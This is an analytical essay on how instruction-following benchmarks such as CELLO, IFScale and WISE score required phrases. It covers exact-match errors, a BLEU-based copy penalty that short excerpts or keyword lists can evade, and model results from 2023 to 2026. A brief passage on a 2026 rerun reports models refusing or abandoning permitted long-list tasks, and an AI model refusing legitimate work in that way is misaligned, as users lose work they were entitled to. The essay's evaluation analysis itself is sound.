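The best measurements of how often matching fails come from question answering, where researchers have had people regrade answers scored by matching. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compares human judgments with exact match on 1,490 different answers that 12 models gave to 301 factual questions from a popular benchmark. Exact match accepts an answer only if the whole of it equals an entry in the answer key, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Two people judged each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and a third settled the 202 disagreements.

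The human judges gave every model a higher score than exact match did, by 24 percentage points on average. The difference was largest for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, when it received only the question. It scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% from the judges. When InstructGPT was first given 64 sample questions with answers, it scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% from the judges. The samples raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its score from the judges by only about four. Most of the exact-match improvement probably came from the model learning to answer in the short form that the answer key uses.

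These errors also changed the ranking. InstructGPT with samples ranked second to last by exact match but first according to the judges. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relationship.

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 answers that the judges accepted and exact match rejected by the reason for the mismatch. About half meant the same as the key in different words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 21% answered questions for which the key listed only some of the possible answers, and 15% were either more specific or less specific than the key, such as "1960" and "July 4, 1960". In most of the remaining cases, the question was ambiguous or the key was wrong.

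Coverage would avoid some of these errors, because it only requires the phrase to appear somewhere in the response. In 10% of the 493 cases, the answer contained the key's wording inside a longer explanation, as in "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". The 24-point gap therefore overstates the problem for coverage.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) provide a closer comparison in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. They counted a chatbot's answer as correct if it contained any accepted answer, which is how coverage works with one required phrase and a list of variants. They used 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and also judged all the answers themselves.

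| System | Natural Questions: matching | Natural Questions: people | TriviaQA: matching | TriviaQA: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 78.4% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 57.9% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 61.8% | 78.8% | 82.1% | 90.2% |
| Bing Chat | 65.4% | 79.9% | 81.6% | 89.6% |

Matching still underestimated accuracy by 15 to 17 points on Natural Questions and by about 8 on TriviaQA. But it ranked the four systems in the same order as people did on both sets, which suggests it can be adequate for ranking models with similar writing styles even when the scores are too low.

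Nearly all the errors were correct answers that matching rejected. Matching and people disagreed on 17.5% of GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions, and people gave a score 17 points higher, so matching rejected a correct answer in about 17% of cases and accepted a wrong one in only about 0.3%. False matches were rare partly because a model answering from memory is unlikely to mention the right answer by accident. They could be more common in CELLO, where a model summarizing an article has all the required phrases in front of it.

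However, giving the model the article probably makes false rejections less common. Kamalloo and colleagues point out that an input text often limits the range of answers a model gives. A model that reads "06:53" will often write "06:53". False rejections are more likely when the user wants a summary in new words or the article's wording is awkward.

Answering in a different language can cause the largest losses. If the article and the list are in Chinese and a model answers in English, "Haicheng City" won't match "海城市". The response would get credit for "4.3" and "06:53" but not for the names, even if they are accurate. This may be one reason some English-centered models score low on CELLO's Chinese tasks. A coverage score doesn't show whether the model misread the article or only answered in the wrong language, though a user who wrote in Chinese may well want a Chinese answer. *Jais 2* (2026),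 a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, treats language as a separate requirement. In its version of IFEval, a response in the wrong language scores zero whatever else it gets right.

Partial credit reduces the damage when the program fails to recognize a correct fact. Suppose a response has all six facts right, but each has an independent 10% chance of appearing in a form that the program rejects. Its expected coverage, the share of facts the program recognizes, is 0.9. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it would pass only if the program recognized all six, which would happen 53% of the time.

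### Accepted variants and other repairs

The most direct fix is to list several accepted forms of each phrase and count the phrase as found if any of them appears. For the date, the list might include "November 14, 2008", "14 November 2008", "Nov. 14, 2008", "2008-11-14" and, for Chinese responses, "2008年11月14日". With similar variants for the time, the response that scored 0.67 in the earthquake example would score 1.

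People do most of the work of listing variants. If CELLO's 414 instructions with input-dependent phrases had six phrases each, and an annotator spent a minute on the variants of each phrase, this would take about 41 hours. Even then, people can't think of every variant in advance. Kamalloo and colleagues found theirs by reading the answers of 12 models and adding the correct ones to the key. A thirteenth model could still word an answer in a way that none of the 12 had.

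Longer lists of accepted phrases also produce more false matches. If an annotator accepts "2008" as a less specific form of the date, a response with the wrong month still gets credit. Someone has to decide how specific an answer must be, which depends on what the user wants to know.

A single pattern can match many variants of an answer. Kamalloo and colleagues tested pattern matching on 444 older questions whose answer keys are regular expressions. Across seven models, it put accuracy an average of 9.9 points lower than human judges did. That is smaller than the 24-point gap for exact match, which was measured on different questions, but an earlier review had removed ambiguous questions from the pattern-matching set. The patterns ranked the models as the judges did, except for the two InstructGPT setups. A question-answering system from 2002 beat all seven models under pattern matching,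 while the judges placed both InstructGPT setups above it.

Another option is to convert dates, times and numbers to a standard form before comparing them. A date parser can match "2008-11-14" to "November 14, 2008" without a list of variants. This approach needs separate rules for each kind of value and each language, and some values are ambiguous. "03/04/2008" is March 4 in the United States and April 3 in Britain. A simple conversion would also miss some correct answers, such as one that gives the time of the earthquake as 22:53 on November 13 in Coordinated Universal Time instead of 06:53 on November 14 in Beijing time. Comparing meanings instead of strings could handle more of these cases, but usually requires using a model in grading.

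Test builders can avoid much of this work by stating the format in the instruction, for example by telling the model to write times as four digits with a colon. The program then has to check for only one form of each time. But the phrase now also tests whether the model followed the format, so a model that writes "6:53 a.m." loses credit even though it read the article correctly.

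## The penalty for copying the input

A response that pastes in the whole input contains every input-dependent phrase, so it would get full marks if scored on coverage alone. He et al. noticed that some models repeat the input when they fail to understand an instruction, especially if the input is long and noisy or the conversation has several turns. They don't report how often this happens.

Their remedy is to multiply coverage by a copy penalty:

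S = (1 − BLEU(response, input)) × coverage

BLEU measures how much wording two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response has a coverage of 0.8 and a BLEU of 0.4 with the input, it scores (1 − 0.4) × 0.8, or 0.48.

### How BLEU works

Papineni and three colleagues introduced BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 to compare machine translations with human ones, which they called references. The copy penalty replaces the human translation with the input text, so a high BLEU, which is good in translation, is bad here.

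For each length from one word to four, the program computes the precision, which is the fraction of the response's n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) that also occur in the input. If the input is "A magnitude 4.3 earthquake hit Haicheng City at 06:53" and the response is "An earthquake hit Haicheng City at dawn", five of the response's seven words occur in the input, so the one-word precision is 5/7.

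| Length of sequence | In the response | Also in the input | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 2 words | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 3 words | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 words | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

A word sequence in the response counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this rule, a response could get perfect one-word precision by repeating a common word. *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score* (Lee, Li and colleagues), a widely used implementation of BLEU, gives the example of a response that consists of "the" written seven times. Only two of the seven count against the reference "the cat is on the mat".

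The program then multiplies the four precisions together and takes the fourth root, which gives a geometric mean of 0.61. If any of the four precisions is zero, the geometric mean is also zero, which matters later for lists of phrases.

The last step is the brevity penalty. A translation system could get high precision by translating only the few words it was likely to get right, so BLEU lowers the result for responses shorter than the reference. If the response has c words and the reference has a larger number r, the result is multiplied by exp(1 − r/c). Otherwise the factor is 1. In the example, c is 7 and r is 9, so the factor is exp(1 − 9/7), or 0.75, and BLEU is 0.61 × 0.75, or 0.46.

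### Where Copy-BLEU came from

He and colleagues took the idea from *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022), which used it for a different purpose. That paper's benchmark, Cognac, gives a model a topic, three example sentences about it and something to avoid. One instruction asks for more sentences about British citizens that don't mention politicians. A model could stay on topic by repeating an example, so the paper reports Copy-BLEU, the highest BLEU score between the output and any of the three examples.

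Chen and colleagues counted Copy-BLEU, like repetition, as a measure of fluency. They kept it separate from their main score, the share of outputs that stayed on topic and avoided the forbidden subject. Copy-BLEU ranged from 0.01 to 0.26 in their main results. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, had the highest value and also the lowest main score of the four systems in that test, 18.4%, which fits the idea that models copy when they don't understand. But a model can also fail without copying, as GPT-3 did with a main score of 20.2% and a Copy-BLEU of only 0.01.

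CELLO multiplies the score by the copying penalty instead of reporting copying separately, and it compares the response with a whole document instead of single sentences. The second change has a large effect because of BLEU's brevity penalty. In Cognac, the output and the examples are all about a sentence long, so the brevity penalty makes little difference and a copied example gets a BLEU close to 1. CELLO's input texts average 528 words, and most responses are much shorter, so the brevity penalty gives them a low BLEU even if the model copied every word from the input.

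### Four responses to a 500-word article

The table shows the effect for a 500-word article. In the first three cases the model copies word for word. In the last, it only lists six required phrases, 11 words in all, in jumbled order.

| Response | Brevity penalty | BLEU | Coverage that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy, 500 words | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Excerpt of 250 words | exp(−1) = 0.37 | 0.37 | 63% |
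| Excerpt of 50 words | exp(−9) = 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| List of phrases, 11 words | Almost 0 | 0 | 100% |

A copy of the full article scores 0, as He and colleagues intended. A copy of half the article keeps most of its credit, and a 50-word excerpt loses practically nothing. A verbatim excerpt must include about 59% of the article to lose half its coverage.

A short excerpt can contain most of the required phrases, because news reports tend to put the main facts first. The opening sentence of CELLO's earthquake article gives the time, date, magnitude, city and province in about 25 words. If the required phrases were those five facts and the depth, a model that copied this sentence and stopped would score 0.83. That score is sometimes deserved, since the sentence might satisfy someone who only asked when the earthquake struck. But the sentence is a poor response for someone who wanted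 a record with separate fields, and only the other criteria would show that.

The list of phrases avoids the copy penalty because it is short and shares no four-word sequence with the article. The second reason would be enough by itself. A response that listed all 500 words of the article in alphabetical order would probably share no four-word sequence with it either, so its BLEU would also be 0, and it would keep its full coverage score as long as the required phrases were single words. The copy penalty therefore penalizes wholesale copying, but not short excerpts or keyword lists.

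The penalty is also weakest for long inputs, where He and colleagues expected the most copying. If a response is a 100-word verbatim excerpt, the penalty removes half its coverage when the input has 169 words, the average for CELLO's extraction tasks. It removes 1.6% when the input has 514 words, the average for summarization, and almost nothing at 1,360 words, the average for structured input. A model that began copying a 1,360-word input and reached an output limit after 500 words would keep 82% of its coverage.

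Oddly, the penalty shrinks when a model copies the input more than once. Suppose a model gets stuck and copies the 500-word article twice. The second copy matches nothing, because each sequence counts only as often as it occurs in the article. All four precisions fall to about 0.5, and the brevity penalty doesn't apply because the response is longer than the article, so the response keeps about half its coverage. With ten copies, it would keep about 90%.

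### Whether another version of BLEU would change the figures

These figures assume the standard version, with sequences of up to four words and the input as the reference. The CELLO paper doesn't specify the version or which text is the reference. Anyone who needs exact values can check the scoring programs in the public *CELLO* repository.

Most of the likely differences would matter little. Many programs use smoothing, which replaces a precision of zero with a small positive number so that one sequence length with no matches doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. The first four smoothing methods that Lee and colleagues provide would not change the three excerpts' scores, because all their precisions are already 1. The list's score would rise slightly above zero, but the brevity penalty would keep it negligible.

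Using shorter sequences wouldn't help either. *DesignQA* (2024), a benchmark about engineering documents, switched from four-word to two-word sequences because the four-word scores were always near zero. The brevity penalty doesn't change, so a verbatim excerpt would get the same BLEU score in both versions.

Swapping the two texts, so that the response is the reference, would make more difference because the brevity penalty would no longer apply to excerpts. BLEU would be about 0.5 for the 250-word excerpt and 0.1 for the 50-word one. The longer excerpt would therefore lose half its coverage, but the shorter one would still lose only 10%.

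Splitting Chinese text into words adds another uncertainty. If a program splits only at spaces, a whole Chinese clause may count as one word, and changing a single character would hide the copying. If it splits the text into characters, unrelated texts share more sequences. Post developed *sacreBLEU* to compute BLEU in a standard way, because differences in programs and settings make published scores hard to compare.

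### Good responses that lose credit

Sometimes the user wants a response that repeats most of the input. He et al. illustrate the copy penalty with the coffee conversation, where the correct response repeats the existing table and adds an origin column.

The penalty can be severe when a correct response repeats most of the input. Suppose the table has a three-word header and five rows of 20 words each. With the user's first request, which is 22 words, the input is 125 words long. A correct response adds "Origin" to the header and a one-word country to each row. Its BLEU with the input is about 0.75, so even with full coverage it scores only about 0.25.

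Stopping after the Starbucks row is one of the mistakes CELLO should catch, but a response that does so scores much higher on this criterion. It contains "Starbucks" and "Brand", the two required phrases in CELLO's illustration, so its coverage is also 1. It has only 25 words, which lowers its BLEU to about 0.02 and raises its score to 0.98.

The count limit would penalize the missing rows. But if CELLO averages the four criteria equally and the short table scores zero for its number of rows, the complete table would score 0.81 overall and the short one 0.75, a much smaller difference than a user would see.

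Other requests have the same problem. One of CELLO's instructions asks the model to merge two JSON records, and a correct result consists mostly of their contents. The problem would be worse for proofreading. If a model corrected five separate misspelled words in a 500-word text and left the rest alone, its BLEU would be 0.97 and it could score at most 0.03. A model that rewrote the text unnecessarily would score higher if it kept the required phrases.

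This is most likely to happen in the multi-turn writing and brainstorming tasks, where users often ask for changes to an earlier answer. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the earlier answers in all these conversations so that every model would start from the same text. A model loses credit for keeping GPT-3.5-turbo's wording where the user had no complaint.

The penalty seems to do little harm to good summaries. Summaries are scored only on their coverage of the required phrases multiplied by the copy penalty, and GPT-4 averaged 0.911, so the penalty can't have lowered its average by more than about 0.09. Low scores are harder to interpret because the paper reports only the product. Baize-V2-13B, a small model, averaged 0.019. It may have copied nearly everything, or its summaries may have contained hardly any of the phrases.

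### Repeating the task description

There is no penalty for copying phrases that the task prescribes, so a response that only repeats the earthquake request gets full marks for including them. The opportunity to gain marks by copying is greatest in planning tasks, which have the longest task descriptions.

He and colleagues don't explain why they left the penalty out. The penalty would be awkward to apply, since a user who specifies a hashtag or a web link wants the model to repeat it exactly. Some tests check only for repetition. *MaXIFE* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of instruction following, includes an instruction to repeat the request before answering it, and scores a response 1 if it opens with the exact request and 0 otherwise.

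Leaving the task description out of the comparison also weakens the penalty on the input-dependent phrases. If a model repeats the whole prompt, the program compares the response only with the input text, so the words of the task description count as original writing and lower the BLEU. The model would keep about 43% of its input-dependent coverage for an extraction instruction of average size and about two-thirds for a planning instruction, while a model that copied only the input would keep none.

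### Other ways to measure copying

One alternative is to measure how much of the response comes from the input, without a brevity penalty. This could be, for instance, the percentage of the response's four-word sequences that also occur in the input. Another option is to measure how much of the input reappears in the response. The table shows both measures for the same examples.

| Response | Share of response copied | Share of input copied |
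|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 100% | 100% |
| 250-word excerpt | 100% | 50% |
| 50-word excerpt | 100% | 10% |
| Jumbled list of phrases | 0% | 2% |
| Complete coffee table | 80% | 82% |

Measuring the share of the response that is copied catches short excerpts, but it is too strict for short answers. "At 06:53 on November 14, 2008" would count as entirely copied, although it correctly answers when the earthquake struck. A program could avoid this by counting only copied passages of about 20 words or more. Neither measure catches the list of phrases, and both would penalize the coffee table.

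The program can't score the coffee table fairly without a measure of how much copying the task requires. GPT-4 answered the instructions when it drafted CELLO's lists, so the researchers could have measured how much those answers overlapped with the input and penalized only responses that overlapped more. The annotators could also have turned off the penalty for instructions that ask for a small change to an existing text, which would have taken a few seconds per instruction.

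A bigger change would be to compare responses with good answers instead of with the input. *BLEUBERI* (2025) uses BLEU in this way, with reference answers written by language models. The scores agreed with human preferences about as well as those of leading reward models, which are trained to predict how people will rate a response. Agreement improved with more references, particularly ones from stronger models. A response that repeats the coffee table would get credit if the reference also repeats it. A pasted 500-word article would score at most about 0.1 against a 50-word summary, because at least nine-tenths of its words would have no match. However, correct responses worded differently from the references would lose credit, as they can with phrase matching.

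A simpler option than any of these would be to report coverage and copying as two separate numbers, as Chen and colleagues did. A reader could then see whether a low score came from missing phrases or from copied text, and ignore the copying figure for tasks where the user wanted the input repeated.

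## What models score, from 2023 to 2026

### CELLO's first results

In 2023, He and colleagues tested 34 models, 19 trained on a large amount of Chinese text and 15 on only a little. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.822, followed by GPT-3.5-turbo with 0.794. The best open model (one that anyone can download) was OpenChat-V3.2, with 0.720. BatGPT-sirius came last with 0.177. All of these models are now several generations old.

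The table gives the scores of six models on the two phrase criteria. The input-dependent scores include the copy penalty, so coverage alone may have been higher.

| Model | Task-prescribed phrases | Input-dependent phrases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.822 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.794 |
| OpenChat-V3.2 | 0.776 | 0.703 | 0.720 |
| ChatGLM | 0.742 | 0.628 | 0.673 |
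| Llama2-chat-13B | 0.280 | 0.342 | 0.402 |
| BatGPT-sirius | 0.069 | 0.206 | 0.177 |

GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.007 higher than GPT-4 on task-prescribed phrases. That amounts to fewer than two of the 239 instructions with such phrases, so the two models were practically level. GPT-4 led by 0.036 on input-dependent phrases, where the lists started from its own answers. That lead could come from a bias in the lists, or GPT-4 could have been better at reading long documents.

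GPT-4 scored 0.796 on input-dependent phrases, below its 0.911 for summarization and 0.889 for question answering, which depend on that criterion alone. If the criterion score is a plain average over instructions, GPT-4 averaged only about 0.70 on the other 217 instructions. Many of those ask the model to change an earlier answer or reformat data from the input, so the copy penalty may explain some of the gap.

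CELLO separated the weaker models, as intended. Model size explained little of the spread in scores. ChatGLM, with 6 billion parameters, beat most of the 13-billion-parameter models. OpenChat-V3.2 scored 0.720 and Llama2-chat-13B scored 0.402, although both started from the same 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and differed only in their later training.

### Later CELLO scores

*From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 40.2 out of 100 for Llama2-chat-13B, which matches the original result. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* reports scores for newer small models. Both papers also report scores after further training on complex instructions.

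| Model | CELLO score | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat-13B | 40.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5 | 79.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 76.2 | 72.6 |

By 2025, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored about as well as the best open model of 2023, which was nearly nine times its size. The trained Qwen2.5-7B matched GPT-3.5-turbo. These comparisons are uncertain because the 2025 paper doesn't rescore any of the original 34 models, and a small change in the scoring program could shift the results.

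CELLO also showed the smallest gap between the two Qwen models among the seven benchmarks in the paper. The larger model led by 5.5 points on CELLO and by 27.5 on IFEval. CELLO's partial credit is probably one reason for the smaller gap.

### Llama2-chat's low scores on Chinese texts

The 2023 results for Llama2-chat, a family of chat models from Meta, are hard to interpret. The models did very badly on questions about Chinese texts and very well on structured data such as tables and code.

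| Model | Question answering | Summarization | Structured data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat-7B | 0.135 | 0.060 | 0.708 |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 0.127 | 0.108 | 0.753 |
| Llama2-chat-70B | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.719 |
| Vicuna-V1.5-13B | 0.765 | 0.723 | 0.630 |
| GPT-4 | 0.889 | 0.911 | 0.727 |

Llama2-chat-13B had the highest structured-data score of the 34 models, including GPT-4. He et al. conclude that Llama2-chat-7B handles formats well but understands Chinese input poorly.

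Replies in English would produce the same pattern, since English names don't match required phrases in Chinese. Structured data is different because the answer is often a path through a file or an exact entry from a table, which stays the same whatever language the reply is in.

Several facts favor this explanation. A model with 70 billion parameters would normally read Chinese better than one with 7 billion, but the three sizes of Llama2-chat scored almost the same. Vicuna-V1.5-13B started from the same Llama 2 model as Llama2-chat-13B and scored 0.765 on question answering, so the underlying model must have had some ability in Chinese. *From Complex to Simple* (He et al.) also reports that the three Llama2-chat models followed IFEval's instructions to respond in a particular language only 16% to 26% of the time, compared with 94% for Vicuna-V1.5-13B.

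In the same paper, the researchers trained two versions of Llama2-chat-13B by different methods, and both then obeyed IFEval's language instructions more than 90% of the time. If English replies were the whole problem, both should have improved a great deal on CELLO, but one rose to 56.1 and the other reached only 44.2. The second version may have kept answering CELLO in English, because IFEval's instructions name the language to use, while a Chinese request only implies it.

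The question remains open, but it should be easy to settle by checking which language Llama2-chat's answers are in. The *CELLO* repository has a folder with the models' responses.

### IFScale: up to 500 words in one report

CELLO's lists are short enough for a person to check. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested much longer ones in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* In their benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a professional business report that includes between 10 and 500 required words. Each word has its own instruction, such as "Include the exact word: 'revenue'". All the words are task-prescribed, and there is no input text.

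The vocabulary comes from annual reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI's o4-mini extracted up to 500 candidate terms from each filing. The researchers dropped very rare words, merged different forms of the same word, removed near-synonyms, and kept the 500 remaining words that were hardest for a small model to predict. They tested each model on lists of 10 to 500 words, in steps of 10, and ran each length five times, which produced 250 reports per model.

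The study tested 20 models, some at more than one reasoning setting. For six of them, the table gives the average percentage of required words that appeared in their reports. The last column gives the result for the longest list as a number of words.

| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words | Words included out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% | 345 |
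| o3 (high reasoning) | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% | 314 |
| Grok 3 | 100% | 98.8% | 86.2% | 61.9% | 310 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% | 245 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% | 43 |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline as the number of required words grows. The best reasoning models stay near 100% up to 150 words or more and then drop, models like GPT-4.1 decline steadily, and the weakest models fall quickly before leveling off at a low percentage.

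Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 39 words from a list of 50, 43 from a list of 100, 42 from a list of 250 and 43 from a list of 500. Its response time stayed between 9 and 12 seconds. It apparently wrote a report of about the same length each time and fitted in about 40 of the words, so its percentage fell mainly because the list grew. A low score on a long list can therefore mean that a model writes short reports, which is a different weakness from losing track of instructions.

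With lists of 150 to 200 words, most models also missed words in the last third more often than in the first third. The difference shrank on longer lists, where they missed words throughout.

**Omissions and altered words.** The scoring program counts a missed word as altered if the report contains at least the first 80% of its letters, as when "strategic" appears instead of "strategy", and as omitted otherwise. With 500 required words, omissions outnumbered altered forms by about 6 to 1 for o3 and 35 to 1 for Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model.

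These ratios probably overstate the omissions a little. The paper's other example of an altered form is "accountable" for "accountability", but the program would count that as an omission under the 80% rule, because the two words share only their first nine letters, or 64% of the longer word.

A model could get full marks by printing the list of words, so the researchers rejected a response and asked the model to try again if the response had fewer than 20 words, contained a run of ten or more single words separated by commas, or failed a coherence check. For that check, o4-mini graded each report from 1 to 10 on clarity and logic, and a report needed at least a 6 to pass.

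The published percentages describe the reports that passed, but the researchers also graded the coherence of the rejected ones. Most models stayed about as coherent on long lists as on short ones, except o3 and o4-mini, whose coherence scores fell below 6. Given a list of 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and included about 314 of the required words. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, more than one in every four words it wrote was a required one.

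Grok 3 wrote about as little but kept a high coherence grade. Its sample report describes an invented company with a battery factory, quantum computing research and a neural interface. The grader, o4-mini, was instructed to ignore whether a report's claims had evidence, so a high grade means only that the text reads smoothly.

### The 2026 rerun

Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) repeated the test in May 2026. Arize sells tools for monitoring and evaluating AI systems, and the article recommends its product, but the company released its code and data. Arize first reran three of the original models. Their scores were within 3 percentage points of the published ones on short lists and within about 10 points at 500 words.

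The newer models scored 100% at 500 words. To find their limits, Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words, and the models then failed in different ways:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000.
- Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at 5,000. It also refused many requests outright, apparently because long lists contained combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide" that triggered a safety filter. Arize removed the dangerous words from the vocabulary and still had to retry often.
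- Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words. Beyond that, it sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report.
- GPT 5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip at 4,000. On very long lists, it sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical.

Arize reproduces a refusal from GPT 5.5 that concerns a list of 4,000 words, and this refusal may explain the dip. Arize made only 92 calls to that model across all list lengths, so one refusal could noticeably lower an average.

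Arize concludes that models have become about ten times better at following instructions, and that developers can now give an AI agent much longer files of rules. The improvement in including words is too large to be an artifact of the test. But some of it must come from models writing longer reports, since a report with 4,950 required words must be at least that long. Arize used Claude to grade the reports' coherence but doesn't give the grades, so it's unclear how well they read. The company also cautions that including named items is only a proxy for following other kinds of rules.

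### The same keyword in different wording

IFScale words every instruction the same way. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when the wording changes but the requirement doesn't. Its test suite, WISE, includes 100 short tasks in which the response must contain a given keyword exactly once. Each model received the requirement in a positive form, a negated form and a form that uses "avoid", and answered each version three times. For word counts, the positive form is "Answer using exactly N words" and one of the "avoid" forms is "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

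| Model | Positive | Negated | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.7% | 79.7% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 88.3% | 91.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 73.7% | 44.3% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.3% | 12.3% | 9.3% |
| Mistral Small | 62.3% | 29.7% | 8.3% |
| Average | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |

The averages leave out a seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose recorded responses were too short to test fairly. GPT-4.1 mini ranked first with the positive wording but fourth with "avoid", more than 50 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a benchmark used only one of these wordings, the choice would affect which model ranked as better at including keywords.

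Most of the additional failures were missing keywords. Across all seven models, the share of responses without the keyword rose from 22.8% with the positive wording to 58.9% with "avoid", while repeated keywords became rarer. Some models may have treated the instruction as a request to avoid the keyword itself. That would be a comprehension failure, which counting the words detects.

Negative wording isn't always harmful. When models had to return only valid JSON, average compliance rose from 13.1% with the positive wording to 20.6% with "avoid". Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend testing each requirement in several wordings and reporting both the average and the worst result.

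Models in 2026 could include 500 required words in a business report but often failed to include one in a short answer, though the two tests differ. Most of the models in WISE, the short-answer test, are small or older, the keyword must appear exactly once instead of at least once, and a response of a sentence or two has less room for an extra word than a report does.

### When the top models score alike

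A benchmark is saturated when the best models have reached its ceiling and their scores no longer differ by more than chance. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes an index of saturation by Akhtar and colleagues. It compares the best score, s1, with the fifth best, s5:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s1 − s5) / SE

SE is a measure of the uncertainty in the difference:

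SE = √[(s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / √n]

Here n is the number of test items. An index near 1 means that the top five models are practically tied, and an index below 0.3 counts as low saturation. In the original IFScale results at 500 words, the best score was 0.689 and the fifth best was 0.521. Counting each required word as a test item, SE is 0.144, R is 1.17 and the index is 0.26, so the test still separated the leading models in 2025. A year later, a list of 500 words could no longer rank the models that all scored 100%.

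Scores can also bunch together well below 100%. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed the top three models at 83.3%, 82.9% and 82.9%. IFBench has about 300 prompts, so the gap between first and second place is roughly one prompt, which is too small to show that the first model is better.

A saturated test can still identify weak models. For example, a developer who needs 50 product names in a catalog can use it to rule out a model that includes only 40. Arize lengthened the list of required words to separate the strongest models, but with 5,000 words on the list, scores also depend on safety filters, output limits and whether the model attempts the task.

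Another option is to pass a report only if it meets every condition. GPT 5.5 included 99% of the words on a list of 5,000, but its report would fail because about 50 words were missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro included 98.4% of the words on a list of only 100. If it missed each word independently, about one report in five would include them all.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) applies this stricter standard to more varied conditions. The study gave 14 models up to 12 conditions at a time, all checkable by a program. Some concerned individual words or letters, and others relations between parts of the text. Models became unreliable beyond five or six conditions. Most failures were nearly independent of one another, so the small risks of failing each condition added up.

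The limit of five or six conditions and Arize's limit of several thousand words rest on different scoring rules, so comparing them directly would exaggerate the difference. The type of condition also matters. As conditions were added, performance on relational conditions fell 2.4 times as fast as on those about words.

Instructions from practical use are harder still. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes AgentIF, a benchmark built from the long instructions that developers give to AI agents. They mix requirements about format, content and tools with rules that apply only in certain cases. The best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions.

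## How a response can contain every phrase and fail to answer

A program that measures coverage looks for each required phrase separately. The result doesn't depend on the order of the phrases, which value goes with which label, whether the surrounding sentence affirms or denies a phrase, or anything else in the response. A response can therefore contain every required phrase and still be wrong.

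### Four responses with full coverage

Suppose the earthquake instruction has the same two lists as earlier, with five field names and six facts from the article. These four invented responses each contain all 11 phrases.

| Response | Text | Coverage, both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | time: 06:53, November 14, 2008; location: Liaoning Province; magnitude: 4.3; depth: 10 kilometers; position: Haicheng City | 1 |
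| Swapped record | time: 06:53, November 14, 2008; location: Liaoning Province; magnitude: 10 kilometers; depth: 4.3; position: Haicheng City | 1 |
| Denial | No earthquake occurred in Haicheng City, Liaoning Province, at 06:53 on November 14, 2008. Reports of its time, location, magnitude (4.3), depth (10 kilometers) and position are false. | 1 |
| Bare list | depth, 06:53, Liaoning Province, time, 4.3, position, 10 kilometers, Haicheng City, magnitude, November 14, 2008, location | 1 |

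The copy penalty lowers each of these four scores by less than 1% if the article has 169 words, the average input length for CELLO's extraction tasks.

CELLO's format criterion would separate some of these responses. The user asked for JSON, so the two records would get full marks for format if the model wrote them with braces and quotation marks, while the denial and the bare list would get zero. The instruction has no count limit, so three criteria remain. With equal weights, the records would score 1 overall and the other two responses 0.67. But the denial would also score 1 if the model put all of it in a single JSON field called "note".

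The swapped record gets full marks on everything. Five labels and five values can be paired in 120 ways, and all 120 have the same coverage, though only one is correct. The correct record would also keep its score if the model added a false statement, for example that the earthquake had destroyed Beijing.

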